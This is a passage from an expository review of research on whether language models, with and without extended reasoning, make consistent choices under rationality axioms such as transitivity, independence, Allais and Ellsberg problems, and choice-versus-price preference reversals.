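Strict monotonicity allows neighbouring win rates to be equal, so a flat curve passes. A model that always chose the first option would win exactly half of its comparisons at every rung, because each rung appears first in half of the trials. All 3,000 of its curves would pass, for a score of 100 percent, even though it ignored what the options said.

A flat curve can also be sensible. If the comparison statement describes the end of a war, a model may prefer it to every version of the generator. So a flat curve doesn't prove that a model is inconsistent, but it provides no evidence that the model responds to the differences between rungs.

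The share of curves with a significant rise helps separate these cases, and it was lower with thinking on in all six models. In Opus 4.6, the clearest example, 80.1 percent of curves never fell with thinking on, but only 58.0 percent rose significantly. At least 22.1 percent therefore never fell but had no significant rise, which means they were flat or nearly flat. With thinking off, that minimum was 12.5 percent. Flatter curves could account for all of Opus 4.6's small gain.

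They could also explain Nemotron's. The share of its curves with a significant rise dropped by more than 15 points, while the share that never fell increased by only 2 points.

Nano did become more consistent in how it responded to the rungs. With thinking off, only 25.3 percent of its curves never fell, so at most that share could have both risen significantly and never fallen. With thinking on, 58.2 percent never fell and 76.8 percent rose significantly. These shares add up to 135 percent, so at least 35 percent of the curves must have done both. The same calculation doesn't settle whether Mini or the full GPT-5.4 became more consistent, although their gains were large.

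Decisiveness may explain much of the change in the curves. Ajayi and colleagues note that most win rates were close to 0 or 1. If thinking makes a model choose one side of a comparison more firmly, more curves will be flat near 0 or 1, where small dips are rare. That would raise strict monotonicity and reduce the number of significant rises, as happened in five of the six models.

Another test asked whether knowing the rung helps predict choices that the researchers had set aside. For each ladder, they fitted a formula to 80 percent of the pairings between rungs and statements:

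P(choose rung t over statement c) = σ(α + β(t − 4) + γ_c)

Here σ converts any number into a probability, α sets the starting level, β measures the effect of moving up one rung, and γ_c allows for some statements being harder to beat. The researchers then scored the formula's predictions on the remaining 20 percent. The score is the chance that the formula gives a higher probability to a trial the rung won than to one it lost, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

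Knowing the comparison statement alone can produce a good score, even if the rung adds no information. The researchers therefore shuffled the rung labels 200 times and recalculated the score each time. The gap between the real score and the average shuffled score measures how much the rung adds.

| Model | Real and shuffled score, off | Gap, off | Real and shuffled score, on | Gap, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
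| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.854 and 0.615 | 0.239 | 0.943 and 0.679 | 0.264 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.933 and 0.675 | 0.258 | 0.954 and 0.705 | 0.249 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.913 and 0.729 | 0.184 | 0.939 and 0.717 | 0.222 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.942 and 0.759 | 0.183 | 0.961 and 0.757 | 0.204 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.891 and 0.526 | 0.365 | 0.953 and 0.656 | 0.297 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.942 and 0.698 | 0.244 | 0.952 and 0.693 | 0.259 |

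Thinking made every model's choices easier to predict, but the part of the score that depends on the rung grew in only four models and shrank in Mini and Nemotron. Scores close to the maximum of 1 leave little room for that part to grow, so small changes in it mean little. For Nemotron, the comparison statement alone predicted far more of the choices when thinking was on. This fits the idea that thinking made the model favor one side of each comparison more strongly and made its choices depend less on the details of each rung.

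The prediction test and strict monotonicity give opposite results for GLM-4.5. Thinking increased the number of curves with dips but slightly strengthened the overall relationship between rungs and choices. Whether thinking made this model more or less consistent depends on whether small reversals matter more than the general trend.

The prompt and the output limits both changed with the thinking setting. With thinking on, GPT-5.4 models had a limit of 150 or 200 tokens per reply, while the other models had 3,000. If the limit covered thinking as well as the answer, GPT-5.4's gains came from very short deliberations. They may also have come only from the questions it could finish, because the researchers excluded replies that contained no readable answer.

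Few other studies have compared the same model's transitivity with thinking on and off, although Tak and colleagues did so when they tested the four axioms.

### Noise around one ranking

Random variation around a single ranking can produce cycles, as the earlier formula for noisy choices showed. Researchers can check for this because such noise leaves a recognizable pattern in the choice rates. Suppose a model picks A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 80 percent of the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that it pick A over C at least half of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 80 percent, the larger of the two rates:

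if P(A over B) ≥ ½ and P(B over C) ≥ ½, then P(A over C) ≥ max[P(A over B), P(B over C)]

The stronger rule makes sense if all options are equally noisy. A is further above C than it is above B, so noise should hide the difference between A and C less often.

Chawla and colleagues tested seven open-weight models against this rule. The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks, choosing the larger city, the isotope with the longer half-life, the funnier joke, or the person a self-driving car should sacrifice. The researchers then estimated how many violations would occur if the choices came from a single ranking with noise. They scored each item by its average win rate and fitted the probability of a win to the difference in scores, requiring that a larger difference never make a win less likely. They then simulated 1,000 sets of choices from these probabilities.

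The models' real choices violated strong stochastic transitivity by more than the simulated choices did. This remained true when the researchers analysed each wording and option order separately, so neither can explain the excess. For example, gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model from OpenAI, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But when the choice was between the athlete and the old woman, it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman.

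A model can break the strong rule without its choices forming a cycle. Suppose a model is sure how much it values A and B but very unsure about C. It might pick A over B 95 percent of the time, B over C 60 percent of the time and A over C 70 percent of the time. These rates break the strong rule, which requires at least 95 percent for A over C, but they fit the ranking A, B, C. The test assumes equal noise for every item, so a violation could come from a single ranking with more noise around some items than others. The gpt-oss-20b example is stronger evidence against a single ranking because the model's majority choices form a complete cycle.

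### Several rankings in one model

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may draw on several rankings, each free of cycles. Suppose a model has three rankings of A, B and C and uses each a third of the time. The table shows its choice from each pair under each ranking.

| Ranking, best to worst | A or B | B or C | A or C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |
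| Majority | A | B | C |

Majority choices can form a cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, even when every individual ranking is transitive. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785 as a problem for elections. It is one reason a cycle can persist no matter how many answers a researcher collects.

If the model picked a new ranking for each question, asking all three questions once would produce a cycle a third of the time, compared with a quarter of the time for a model that answered by coin flip. If it kept one ranking throughout a conversation, its answers within that conversation would never form a cycle, and its inconsistency would appear only across conversations.

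Mixtures of rankings can't explain every cycle. Any transitive ranking agrees with at most two of the three choices "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

The three rates in the example are each two-thirds, so they add up to 2, which is exactly the limit. A model that made each of these choices 80 percent of the time would have a total of 2.4, which no mixture of transitive rankings could produce.

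Chawla and colleagues fitted mixtures of up to five rankings and tested them on pairs they had held back. In most cases, the mixtures predicted the choices at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives. On moral dilemmas, the human data also split into several rankings. The most common ranking favored protecting children and pregnant women, while another favored protecting doctors and executives.

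A model can have several rankings without having several sets of values. A Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver, the 19th-largest city in the United States, third in two of its city rankings and 41st in its main one. City size has a correct answer, so this difference reflects confusion about a fact. Mixtures of rankings also don't explain every inconsistency. A single ranking was enough to describe the choices Google's Gemma 4 made in the moral dilemmas, but those choices still violated strong stochastic transitivity by more than noise would predict.

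The study included two models built on the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 network, the chat version and the R1-trained model, but it didn't switch thinking on and off. The table shows how far, on average, their choice rates fell short of strong stochastic transitivity, beyond the shortfall a single noisy ranking would produce. A value of 0.03 means an extra shortfall of 3 percentage points.

| Task | Qwen2.5 14B, chat | R1-trained Qwen, 14B |
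|---|---|---|
| City populations | 0.030 | 0.017 |
| Half-lives | 0.055 | 0.021 |
| Jokes | 0.038 | 0.024 |
| Moral dilemmas | 0.039 | 0.078 |

The reasoning model did better on both factual tasks and on jokes, but its excess on moral dilemmas was twice as large. This comparison covers only one pair of models, whose later training differed in several ways. Still, the results are consistent with the idea that reasoning helps a model settle facts but leads it to weigh different considerations in different moral comparisons.

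### Moral choices without thinking

Wasson and colleagues collected moral choices from five models with thinking off, and the results show how orderly models can be without deliberation. Each set of questions paired seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty and protection from physical harm, with one another, for 21 choices. Each model answered 12 sets, one for each combination of six severity levels and two option orders, which made 60 sets in total.

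In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's majority choices fitted a single ranking. If each of the 21 majority choices in a set were a coin flip, they would fit a ranking only 0.24 percent of the time (7! ÷ 2²¹). Only 8 sets met the stricter requirement that the model follow its ranking with at least 90 percent probability on every pair. GPT-5.2 accounted for 6 of those 8, and its majority choices fitted a ranking in 10 of its 12 sets. A model can therefore have fairly orderly preferences without a thinking phase.

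Position bias may have created some of the rankings. At one level of severity, reversing the order of the options almost reversed Grok's ranking. Physical harm fell from the most serious violation to the second least serious. Position bias would produce this result if the researchers listed the seven principles in a fixed sequence.

Wasson and colleagues found that only 13 of the 60 sets fitted a mixture of transitive rankings, where fitting required all 21 probabilities to be compatible with a mixture. Chawla and colleagues tested whether a mixture predicts choices better than one ranking does. A mixture can do so without fitting perfectly, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

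A set of choices can also pass one of these tests and fail the other. If a model always picks A over B and B over C but picks A over C only half of the time, its majority choices don't contradict the ranking A, B, C. But no mixture of rankings could produce those rates, because any ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. If the model instead picks A over B, B over C and C over A 60 percent of the time each, its majority choices form a cycle, but a mixture of rankings could produce those rates.

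Wasson and colleagues leave open whether deliberation would make moral choices more transitive.

### Choices from a budget

Economists often test consistency by asking people to divide a budget between goods as prices change, then checking their choices against the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). Someone who buys one bundle when they could have afforded another reveals that they like the first at least as much. If the other bundle would have cost less, they reveal that they like the first more. Choices violate GARP if these preferences form a cycle in which at least one bundle is liked more than the next.

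Suppose a model has $12 to spend on apples and pears. When apples cost $1 and pears $2, it buys two apples and five pears. When the prices are reversed, it buys five apples and two pears. Each time, it buys more of the more expensive fruit and spends all $12, though the other bundle would have cost only $9. These choices reveal a preference for each bundle over the other, which violates GARP.

Budget tests can show how serious an inconsistency is. A common score is the largest fraction by which the budgets can be multiplied so that the contradictions disappear. Here it is 9 ÷ 12, or 0.75, and a perfectly consistent buyer scores 1. This score is more informative than a count of cycles, because a near-tie adds as much to the count as a costly mistake.

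Few researchers have given budget tests to reasoning models, and none of the experiments above used one. A high score would also be hard to interpret. A model can satisfy GARP at any prices by spending half of its money on each good, which requires only division. It might split its money evenly between apples and pears, but buy only the cheaper good when the same problem concerns medicines. It would score 1 on both sets of choices, so a researcher would have to compare the two to find the inconsistency.

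## The independence axiom and expected-value calculation

A model that ranks gambles by expected value automatically obeys the independence axiom, so it can pass a test of the axiom just by doing arithmetic. This is a bigger problem for tests of independence than for any other test of consistency. Tak and colleagues found that thinking raised compliance with the axioms, but they told their models to maximize money in two of their four tests, including the one for independence. The classic questions don't set that goal, but no published study seems to have given them to a model that is clearly a reasoning model.

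### The Allais choices

Allais's best-known problem, as *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility* (2026) presents it, consists of two choices:

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | A: $1 million for certain | B: 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Choice 2 | C: 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | D: 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

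People commonly choose A and then D. No utility function allows this combination. Let u₁ be the utility of $1 million and u₅ the utility of $5 million, and set the utility of nothing at 0. Then

A over B: u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.89u₁, so 0.11u₁ > 0.10u₅

D over C: 0.10u₅ > 0.11u₁

Choosing both A and D is contradictory, because choosing A means that $5 million is worth less than 1.1 times as much to the agent as $1 million, and choosing D means that it is worth more than that.

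A and B share an 89 percent chance of $1 million. Replacing that $1 million with nothing turns A into C and B into D. Under the independence axiom, changing the shared part should not affect which option is preferred.

Kahneman and Tversky found the same pattern in 1979 with smaller sums. When people chose between a 33 percent chance of $2,500 and a 34 percent chance of $2,400, 83 percent chose the first option. Adding a 66 percent chance of $2,400 to both options made the second a sure $2,400, and only 18 percent chose the first. The first of the three pairs that Ge and colleagues used is the choice between 33 and 34 percent chances, with the amounts divided by 25. Their experiment did not include the matching pair with a sure amount, so it can't show whether a model obeys independence.

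Whether the Allais pattern breaks the axiom depends on what counts as an outcome. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) shows that the pattern can satisfy independence if an outcome includes what the agent would have received from the other option. Winning nothing after turning down a sure million is then a different outcome from winning nothing from a gamble that was unlikely to win. Under this definition, the axiom rules out fewer choices, so most tests define outcomes as sums of money.

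Another version of the test divides both chances of winning by the same number, as in the earlier choices between $30 and $45. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) argues that this version is biased against expected utility when choices are partly random. Suppose a model picks the sure $30 88 percent of the time. Dividing the chances by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four. With the same noise in the logistic formula used earlier, the model would then pick the $30 option only 62 percent of the time. It would seem to shift towards the human pattern even though its preference hadn't changed. The million-dollar version avoids this problem because the difference in expected utility is the same in both choices.

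### Why expected value is enough

An agent that ranks gambles by expected value gives each one a number. It can compare any two numbers, and numbers never form a cycle, so completeness and transitivity follow. The expected value of a mixture is the weighted average of its parts, so it rises smoothly as the better part becomes more likely, which gives continuity. For independence, mix gambles L and M with a third gamble N, keeping a share α of the original:

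EV(αL + (1−α)N) − EV(αM + (1−α)N) = α × [EV(L) − EV(M)]

N cancels out of the expected-value comparison, so mixing it in shrinks the difference between L and M but can't reverse it. In the Allais problem, B is worth $1.39 million on average against $1 million for A, and D is worth $500,000 against $110,000 for C. An agent that maximizes expected value therefore chooses B and D, which is consistent with the axiom.

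*Decision-Making Paradoxes in Humans vs Machines* (Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz, 2024) reports that GPT-4, a chat model from 2023, chose the option with the higher expected value in every Kahneman and Tversky question it was given. When one option was a sure $2,400, GPT-4 calculated that the gamble had an expected value of $2,409 and chose it, though it noted that a very risk-averse person might prefer the certainty. GPT-4 had no reasoning training, but it could write out its calculation before answering.

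Other chat models behave similarly. The review *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make almost perfectly rational choices between gambles when they write out a chain of thought. Without one, their choices are noisy and sometimes ignore the probabilities.

### Four tests with thinking on and off

Tak and colleagues tested the four axioms separately. The models could answer "A", "B" or "Indifferent". The table gives an example of each test.

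| Axiom | Example | What counts as compliance | Told to maximize money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | $100 today or $105 tomorrow, asked in both orders | The same choice in both orders | No |
| Transitivity | Which is morally better: a lie that saves a life, a truth that leads to a death, or a silence that leads to a death (compared in pairs) | No cycle among the three | No |
| Continuity | $20 for certain, or a p percent chance of $30 and otherwise $10, with p rising from 0 to 100 in steps of 5 | A single switch from the sure amount to the gamble | Yes |
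| Independence | A 67 percent chance of $30 or a 67 percent chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases | The same preference as before the mixing | Yes |

Compliance rose across model families and sizes when thinking was on. Tak and colleagues removed the randomness from the models' output, so the gain can't come from less random sampling. They conclude that models without thinking often fail even basic requirements of rationality, and that there is no sound basis for using them in economic settings.

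The continuity and independence tests provide little evidence about a model's own preferences, because Tak and colleagues told the models what goal to pursue. They needed to know in advance which gamble a model should rank higher, but a stated goal also gives each question a correct answer. In the continuity example, the gamble is worth more than $20 on average once p passes 50. A model that switches back and forth has miscalculated or failed to follow the instruction, while a model that switches once has only shown that it can do the sum.

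The independence example is easier still. Both options offer the same odds, so anyone who likes money will choose the larger prize, whatever their attitude to risk. Someone who violates independence by making the usual Allais choices would still pass the test. To detect the violation, a test needs to offer a safer option with a smaller prize and a riskier one with a larger prize, and leave the choice between them open.

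An agent can also pass the continuity test while violating the continuity axiom. Suppose an agent refuses any gamble that might leave it with $10, however small the chance. It is never indifferent between a sure $20 and a mixture of $30 and $10, which violates continuity. In the test, it takes the sure $20 up to p = 95 and the $30 at p = 100, so it switches only once and passes.

The completeness and transitivity tests are more informative because they include questions without a stated goal. A model fails the completeness test if its choice depends on the order of the options, so thinking may have helped by reducing position bias. That would be a real gain in consistency, and calculating expected value can't produce it in a choice between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. The moral example of transitivity is easier to pass, because a model that prefers the lie that saves a life to both other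 options can't form a cycle, whichever of those two it prefers.

Buchanan and Foster's results also suggest that models can have a ranking without thinking. Their twelve models chose between investment portfolios with different expected returns and risks, and no prompt told them how to weigh return against risk. After averaging out the effect of position, Buchanan and Foster found that every model passed all the continuity tests. Every model also always favoured a portfolio that was better on both return and risk. The transitivity score was 0.857 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and at least 0.957 for the other eleven. Tak and colleagues' completeness test counts position bias as a failure, so a model that answers without thinking can evidently fail it despite having an orderly ranking.

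### Expected value without an instruction

Thinking models also followed expected value when nobody told them to maximize money, so that instruction doesn't fully explain their choices. Tak and colleagues stated no goal when they offered the choices described earlier between a gamble and a sure amount, which ranged from $10 to $100. With thinking on, the small model Qwen3-4B behaved as though each extra dollar were worth as much as the one before, and it weighted outcomes by their stated probabilities. It also showed little sign of weighing losses more heavily than gains when it accepted or refused coin flips with gains and losses of $5 to $14.

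Some models without thinking did much worse on the coin flips. In the fitted results, a larger possible loss sometimes made them more likely to accept a bet. A taste for risk doesn't easily explain this, and Tak and colleagues treat it as a failure to understand the task. Thinking therefore seems to help models work out what a gamble offers.

It is harder to tell whether the models follow expected value out of preference or because they habitually treat such questions as arithmetic problems. Both would produce the same answers at these stakes, where risk neutrality is sensible for most people. The answers should differ when the stakes are large enough for caution to matter, or when the question has no numbers to multiply.

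### Questions that arithmetic can't settle

The million-dollar Allais choices meet the first of these conditions. There are four possible combinations of answers:

| Answers | Obeys independence | Follows expected value |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | Yes | No |
| B and D | Yes | Yes |
| A and D (the common human pattern) | No | No |
| B and C | No | No |

A model that reliably chose A and C would provide the strongest evidence, because it would obey independence while passing up the larger average payoff. Choosing B and D would also be consistent, but a model could do that just by calculating expected values.

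The published Allais tests mostly cover chat models. *A Simple Test of Expected Utility Theory with GPT* found that a version of GPT-3.5 violated independence in the opposite direction to people. Puutio and Do tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, a smaller GPT model and an unspecified DeepSeek model, and report an average violation rate of 36 percent, which they describe as close to human behaviour. But if a violation means any mismatch between two choices, noise could produce the same rate. A model that followed one consistent preference 76 percent of the time in each choice would give mismatched answers in 36 percent of pairs (2 × 0.76 × 0.24).

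No published Allais test appears to cover o1, o3 or later reasoning models, and none clearly covers DeepSeek-R1. It is therefore unknown whether reasoning models obey independence when expected value doesn't decide the choice.

A researcher could also test independence with options that have the same expected value in each choice. The first choice might be between a sure $30 and a 75 percent chance of $40, and the second between a 25 percent chance of $30 and an 18.75 percent chance of $40. Payne's options had equal expected values, but they didn't include the matched pairs the test needs.

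*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) removes prices and asks models for their own preferences between lotteries over invented goods. One lottery offers a 50% chance of 10 "Tenits" and a 50% chance of 10 "Tanas". The alternative is a guaranteed 10, 8 or 5 units of one good. The goods have no market value, so a model can't calculate an expected value without first assigning its own value to each.

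These questions can reveal a violation of independence without the experimenter knowing which good the model prefers. Under the axiom, the lottery must be at least as good as a sure 10 of the good the model likes less, because it replaces half the chance of getting that good with an equal chance of something no worse. If the model also prefers more to less, the lottery must be better than a sure 8 of that good. A model that chooses a sure 8 Tenits over the lottery, and also a sure 8 Tanas over the lottery, therefore breaks the axiom. No assignment of values to the two goods can justify both choices, even if they seem cautious.

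A more detailed test would map a model's preferences over all gambles on the same three prizes. Economists draw these gambles as points in a triangle, with one prize at each corner. Under expected utility, the lines joining equally good gambles must be straight and parallel. Their slope depends on the agent's tastes, so a cautious agent and a risk-neutral one can both pass. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) mapped the preferences of a chat model, Gemma-2-9B, in this way. They did not resemble the pattern predicted by expected utility or by prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of human choice. A map of a reasoning model's preferences would show whether its lines are parallel and, if so, whether they have the slope that expected value implies.

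### A game with infinite expected value

The St. Petersburg game, an old puzzle, shows that calculating expected value in one question doesn't guarantee consistency with the next. A player flips a coin until it lands heads, winning $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The prize doubles as its probability halves, so each possible length of game adds $1 to the expected value. The expected value is therefore infinite, yet people will pay only a small amount to play.

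*Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 28 models for the most they would pay to play the game. The prompt stated no goal and required a single number as the answer. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 models gave finite bids, and the median was $10. The researchers then limited the game to 20 flips, which reduces its expected value to $21, and 26 of the 28 models bid in line with that figure.

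Most of these models seem to have calculated a bid when a calculation was possible and otherwise given a number that sounded reasonable. The original game pays at least as much as the shortened one for every sequence of flips, so anyone who prefers more money to less should bid at least as much for the original. But the reported figures imply that at least 11 models bid inconsistently, offering $10 or less for the original and about $21 for the shortened version.

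The study wasn't designed to compare reasoning models with chat models, and chat models couldn't write out their working because they were asked for only a number. The bidding task would be a useful test for reasoning models because it has no stated goal and a large possible payoff, and calculating expected value doesn't give a usable bid for the original game.

### Ambiguity aversion

Expected value also gives little guidance when the probabilities are unknown. Tak and colleagues offered a prize for drawing a red ball from one of two urns. One urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held 50 red and black balls in an unspecified mix. Since nothing suggested that either colour was more common, a $30 prize was worth $15 on average from both urns. Most models still chose the urn with the known mix almost every time, far more often than people typically do. This preference for known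 odds over unknown ones is called ambiguity aversion.

Tak and colleagues list it among the main ways thinking models depart from expected utility. But thinking doesn't seem to cause it, since most models without thinking showed it too. The chat version of Olmo 3 appeared to be an exception, but Tak and colleagues found that its choices largely followed the order of the options.

Expected value doesn't explain this preference, but the test doesn't prove that the preference is inconsistent. The two urns have the same expected value, so a model can always pick the known one without lowering its average winnings. It might also estimate that the unknown urn holds fewer red balls. Ruling that out would require offering the same bet on black. A model that preferred the known urn for both colours would have to assign red and black each a probability below 50 percent in the unknown urn, but the two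 must add up to 100 percent because every ball is red or black. Raising the prize for the unknown urn to $31 would show whether the model would give up money for known odds.

A fuller test, which Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, does expose an inconsistency. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The player first chooses between winning on red and winning on yellow, and then between winning on red or black and winning on yellow or black. Most people choose red in the first case, which implies

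P(red) > P(yellow)

They then choose yellow or black, which implies

P(yellow) + P(black) > P(red) + P(black)

Black cancels out, leaving P(yellow) > P(red), the opposite of the first result. The reasoning is similar to that behind the independence axiom, because adding the same winning colour to both bets should not change which is better.

GPT-4 made the common human choices here, although Nobandegani and colleagues had found it consistent on the Allais questions, where the odds are known. Its explanation for the second choice was that yellow or black gave a higher chance of winning because the number of winning balls was always 60. That number is not necessarily higher, since red or black could cover anywhere from 30 to 90 balls. GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning in both experiments, but when the odds were unknown it chose consistently only when the researchers gave it a general principle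 to reason from.

Expected value also doesn't determine whether to accept a delayed payment. With thinking on, Qwen3-4B's choices implied that it required less extra money for a longer wait. Taken literally, this means it might choose $85 in six months over a smaller sum today, but choose that smaller sum over $85 in a week. The larger Qwen3-8B required more money for longer waits, as a sensible agent would, with thinking on or off.

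### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

The independence of irrelevant alternatives is a different rule from the independence axiom, despite the similar name. The axiom concerns mixing two gambles with a third, whereas the independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that adding a third option to the menu not change how the agent compares the original two. Someone who prefers tea to coffee should not switch to coffee on learning that cocoa is also available.

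Buchanan and Foster tested this by adding a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than either of the others. Nobody who likes returns and dislikes risk would choose it. They used a strict version of the rule, under which even the odds of choosing A over B must stay the same. If D is the change in the logarithm of those odds, then

score = 2 ÷ (1 + e^|D|)

A score of 1 means that the third portfolio had no effect. For each model, the table shows how much the odds in a single comparison would change at that model's average score. Decisiveness here is how much one extra percentage point of risk-adjusted return changes the log odds.

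| Model | Score | Factor by which the odds change | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.122 | 15.4 | 1.48 |
| GPT-4o | 0.301 | 5.6 | 0.38 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.498 | 3.0 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.802 | 1.5 | 1.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.920 | 1.2 | 0.04 |

The models did worse on the independence axiom than on transitivity or continuity, but a low score rarely means that a model changed its choice. If Gemma 4 chose A over B 99.9 percent of the time, dividing the odds by 15.4 would still leave it choosing A 98.5 percent of the time. Buchanan and Foster note that the added portfolio mostly changed the strength of a preference, not its direction. Choices change only when two options are nearly tied.

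The score also tends to penalize decisive models. Buchanan and Foster trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have the same nearly risk-neutral attitude but different levels of decisiveness. As decisiveness rose from 1 to 2 to 4, the score fell from 0.948 to 0.857 to 0.496. A reasoning model could therefore score badly even if it always made the same choice. But Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored well despite being very decisive, so decisiveness doesn't fully explain the scores. Buchanan and Foster link low scores to position bias, which was often severe in low-scoring models.

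Their training experiment also shows that consistency doesn't require expected-value calculation or a long chain of thought. They trained another copy of the same Llama model to be clearly risk-averse, using rewards for consistency that DeepSeek-R1's training lacked. The training penalized the model if its preference between two portfolios changed when they swapped places or when a worse third one was added. The resulting model treated identical portfolios almost equally and had nearly the risk attitude the researchers had specified. In the transitivity test, 5 of its 120 scored triples still formed cycles.

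Buchanan and Foster also asked four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing. The table shows their estimates of position bias as the chance that a model would pick the first of two equally good portfolios.

| Model | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 93% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 59% | 82% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58% | 24% |

Reasoning increased position bias in all four models, and in Qwen3-8B the bias shifted to the second option. Reasoning also made the models more responsive to return and risk, but not enough to offset the increase in bias. When Llama 3.1 8B answered directly, listing an option first had the same effect on its choice as adding 4.5 percentage points of return. When it reasoned before answering, the equivalent was 14.4 points. This equivalent return also rose in the other three models.

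This result seems to conflict with Ge and colleagues' finding that order barely affected reasoning models, but Buchanan and Foster prompted these models to reason instead of testing models trained to do so. They also still measured each choice by the probability of a single answer letter. A model's explanation has usually settled on an option before that letter, so the probability is weak evidence of what another chain of thought would have concluded. To choose a portfolio, a model also had to weigh return against risk, which depends on its attitude to risk, whereas expected value can decide each of Ge and colleagues' gambles. Buchanan and Foster don't report how reasoning affected the models' response to a third portfolio.

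## Choosing an option versus putting a price on it

Anyone who prefers one bet to another should also put a higher price on the bet they prefer. This is a case of procedure invariance, the requirement that two ways of asking for the same preference give the same ranking. It differs from frame invariance in that it concerns the kind of answer requested rather than how the options are described. Violations can cause trouble when a company uses one model both to recommend options and to price them.

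A model that calculates expected values can pass this test too, by choosing the bet with the higher average payoff and quoting that average as its price. Researchers therefore tend to use pairs of bets with nearly the same expected value, where the calculation barely favours either.

### Preference reversals in people

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, the psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked 173 students to choose between a safer bet with a modest prize and a riskier bet with a large one. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1, while the riskier bet had a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. Both are worth about $3.95 on average. About an hour later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of the 173 students,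 127 priced the riskier bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. The opposite reversal was rare. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) reported the same pattern among gamblers using their own money in a Las Vegas casino. When both bets were favourable, players priced the riskier bet higher 81 percent of the time after choosing the safer one, but priced the safer bet higher only 10 percent of the time after choosing the riskier one.

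A trader can exploit these reversals with a money pump. Suppose a player values the riskier bet at $7 and the safer one at $4, but would rather play the safer one. The trader sells the player the riskier bet for $7, swaps it for the safer bet, and buys that back for $4. The trader ends up with both bets and $3 of the player's money. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed eleven students who had reversed their preferences in a version of the experiment with real payouts. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing about the money pump, and two refused to change anything.

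### Four models at low and high reasoning settings

A preregistered experiment in 2026 ran this test on Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5, each at its lowest and highest reasoning settings. It used 28 pairs of bets, each with one safer and one riskier bet. In some pairs the two bets had nearly equal expected values, while in others one had a modest advantage. Eight further pairs, in which one bet was plainly better, served as a check.

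For each pair, the experimenter asked which bet the model preferred and what it would sell each bet for. The three questions went out in separate calls, so the model couldn't see its other answers. The design required 25,920 calls:

(28 + 8) pairs × 3 questions × 3 prompt formats × 2 settings × 4 models × 10 repetitions = 25,920

The score uses two numbers. One is p, the share of answers that choose the safer bet. The other is q, the chance that the safer bet has the higher price when one of the model's prices for each bet is drawn at random, with ties counting as half. Then

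inconsistency = p × (1 − q) + (1 − p) × q

If a model chooses the safer bet 80 percent of the time and puts the higher price on that bet 35 percent of the time, its inconsistency is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35, or 0.59. The first term is the usual human reversal, in which the model chooses the safer bet but puts a higher price on the riskier one. The second term is the opposite reversal.

This formula pairs choices with prices at random. The experimenter also calculated how much disagreement would remain if they were paired as favourably as possible:

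forced minimum = |p − q|

In the example, the safer bet is chosen 80 times out of 100 but priced higher only 35 times out of 100. In at least 45 of every 100 cases, then, the safer bet must be chosen while the riskier one is priced higher, so the forced minimum is 0.45.

A model that answers every question by coin flip has p = q = 0.5. Its inconsistency rate is 0.25 + 0.25, or 50 percent, because half of its choices disagree with its prices by chance. Its forced minimum is zero because it favours the safer bet equally often in both procedures. The inconsistency rate therefore includes random noise, while the forced minimum excludes it if there are enough samples.

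The table gives the averages for the main prompt format, which stated probabilities as decimals.

| | Lowest setting | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Chose the safer bet, priced the riskier higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the riskier bet, priced the safer higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Forced minimum | 34.2% | 27.1% |

Inconsistency fell by 17.7 percentage points, but the lowest level possible under any pairing of the same answers fell by only 7.1. The other 10.6 points, or 60 percent of the improvement, came from a reduction in disagreement that better pairing could have removed. Much of the improvement could therefore reflect greater decisiveness. At both settings, about four-fifths of the inconsistency was in the direction typical of humans.

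All four models became more consistent at the highest setting, Claude Opus 4.7 the most and GPT-5.5 the least. Inconsistency was low on the eight check pairs, which suggests the models could compare bets when probability and payoff did not favor different bets.

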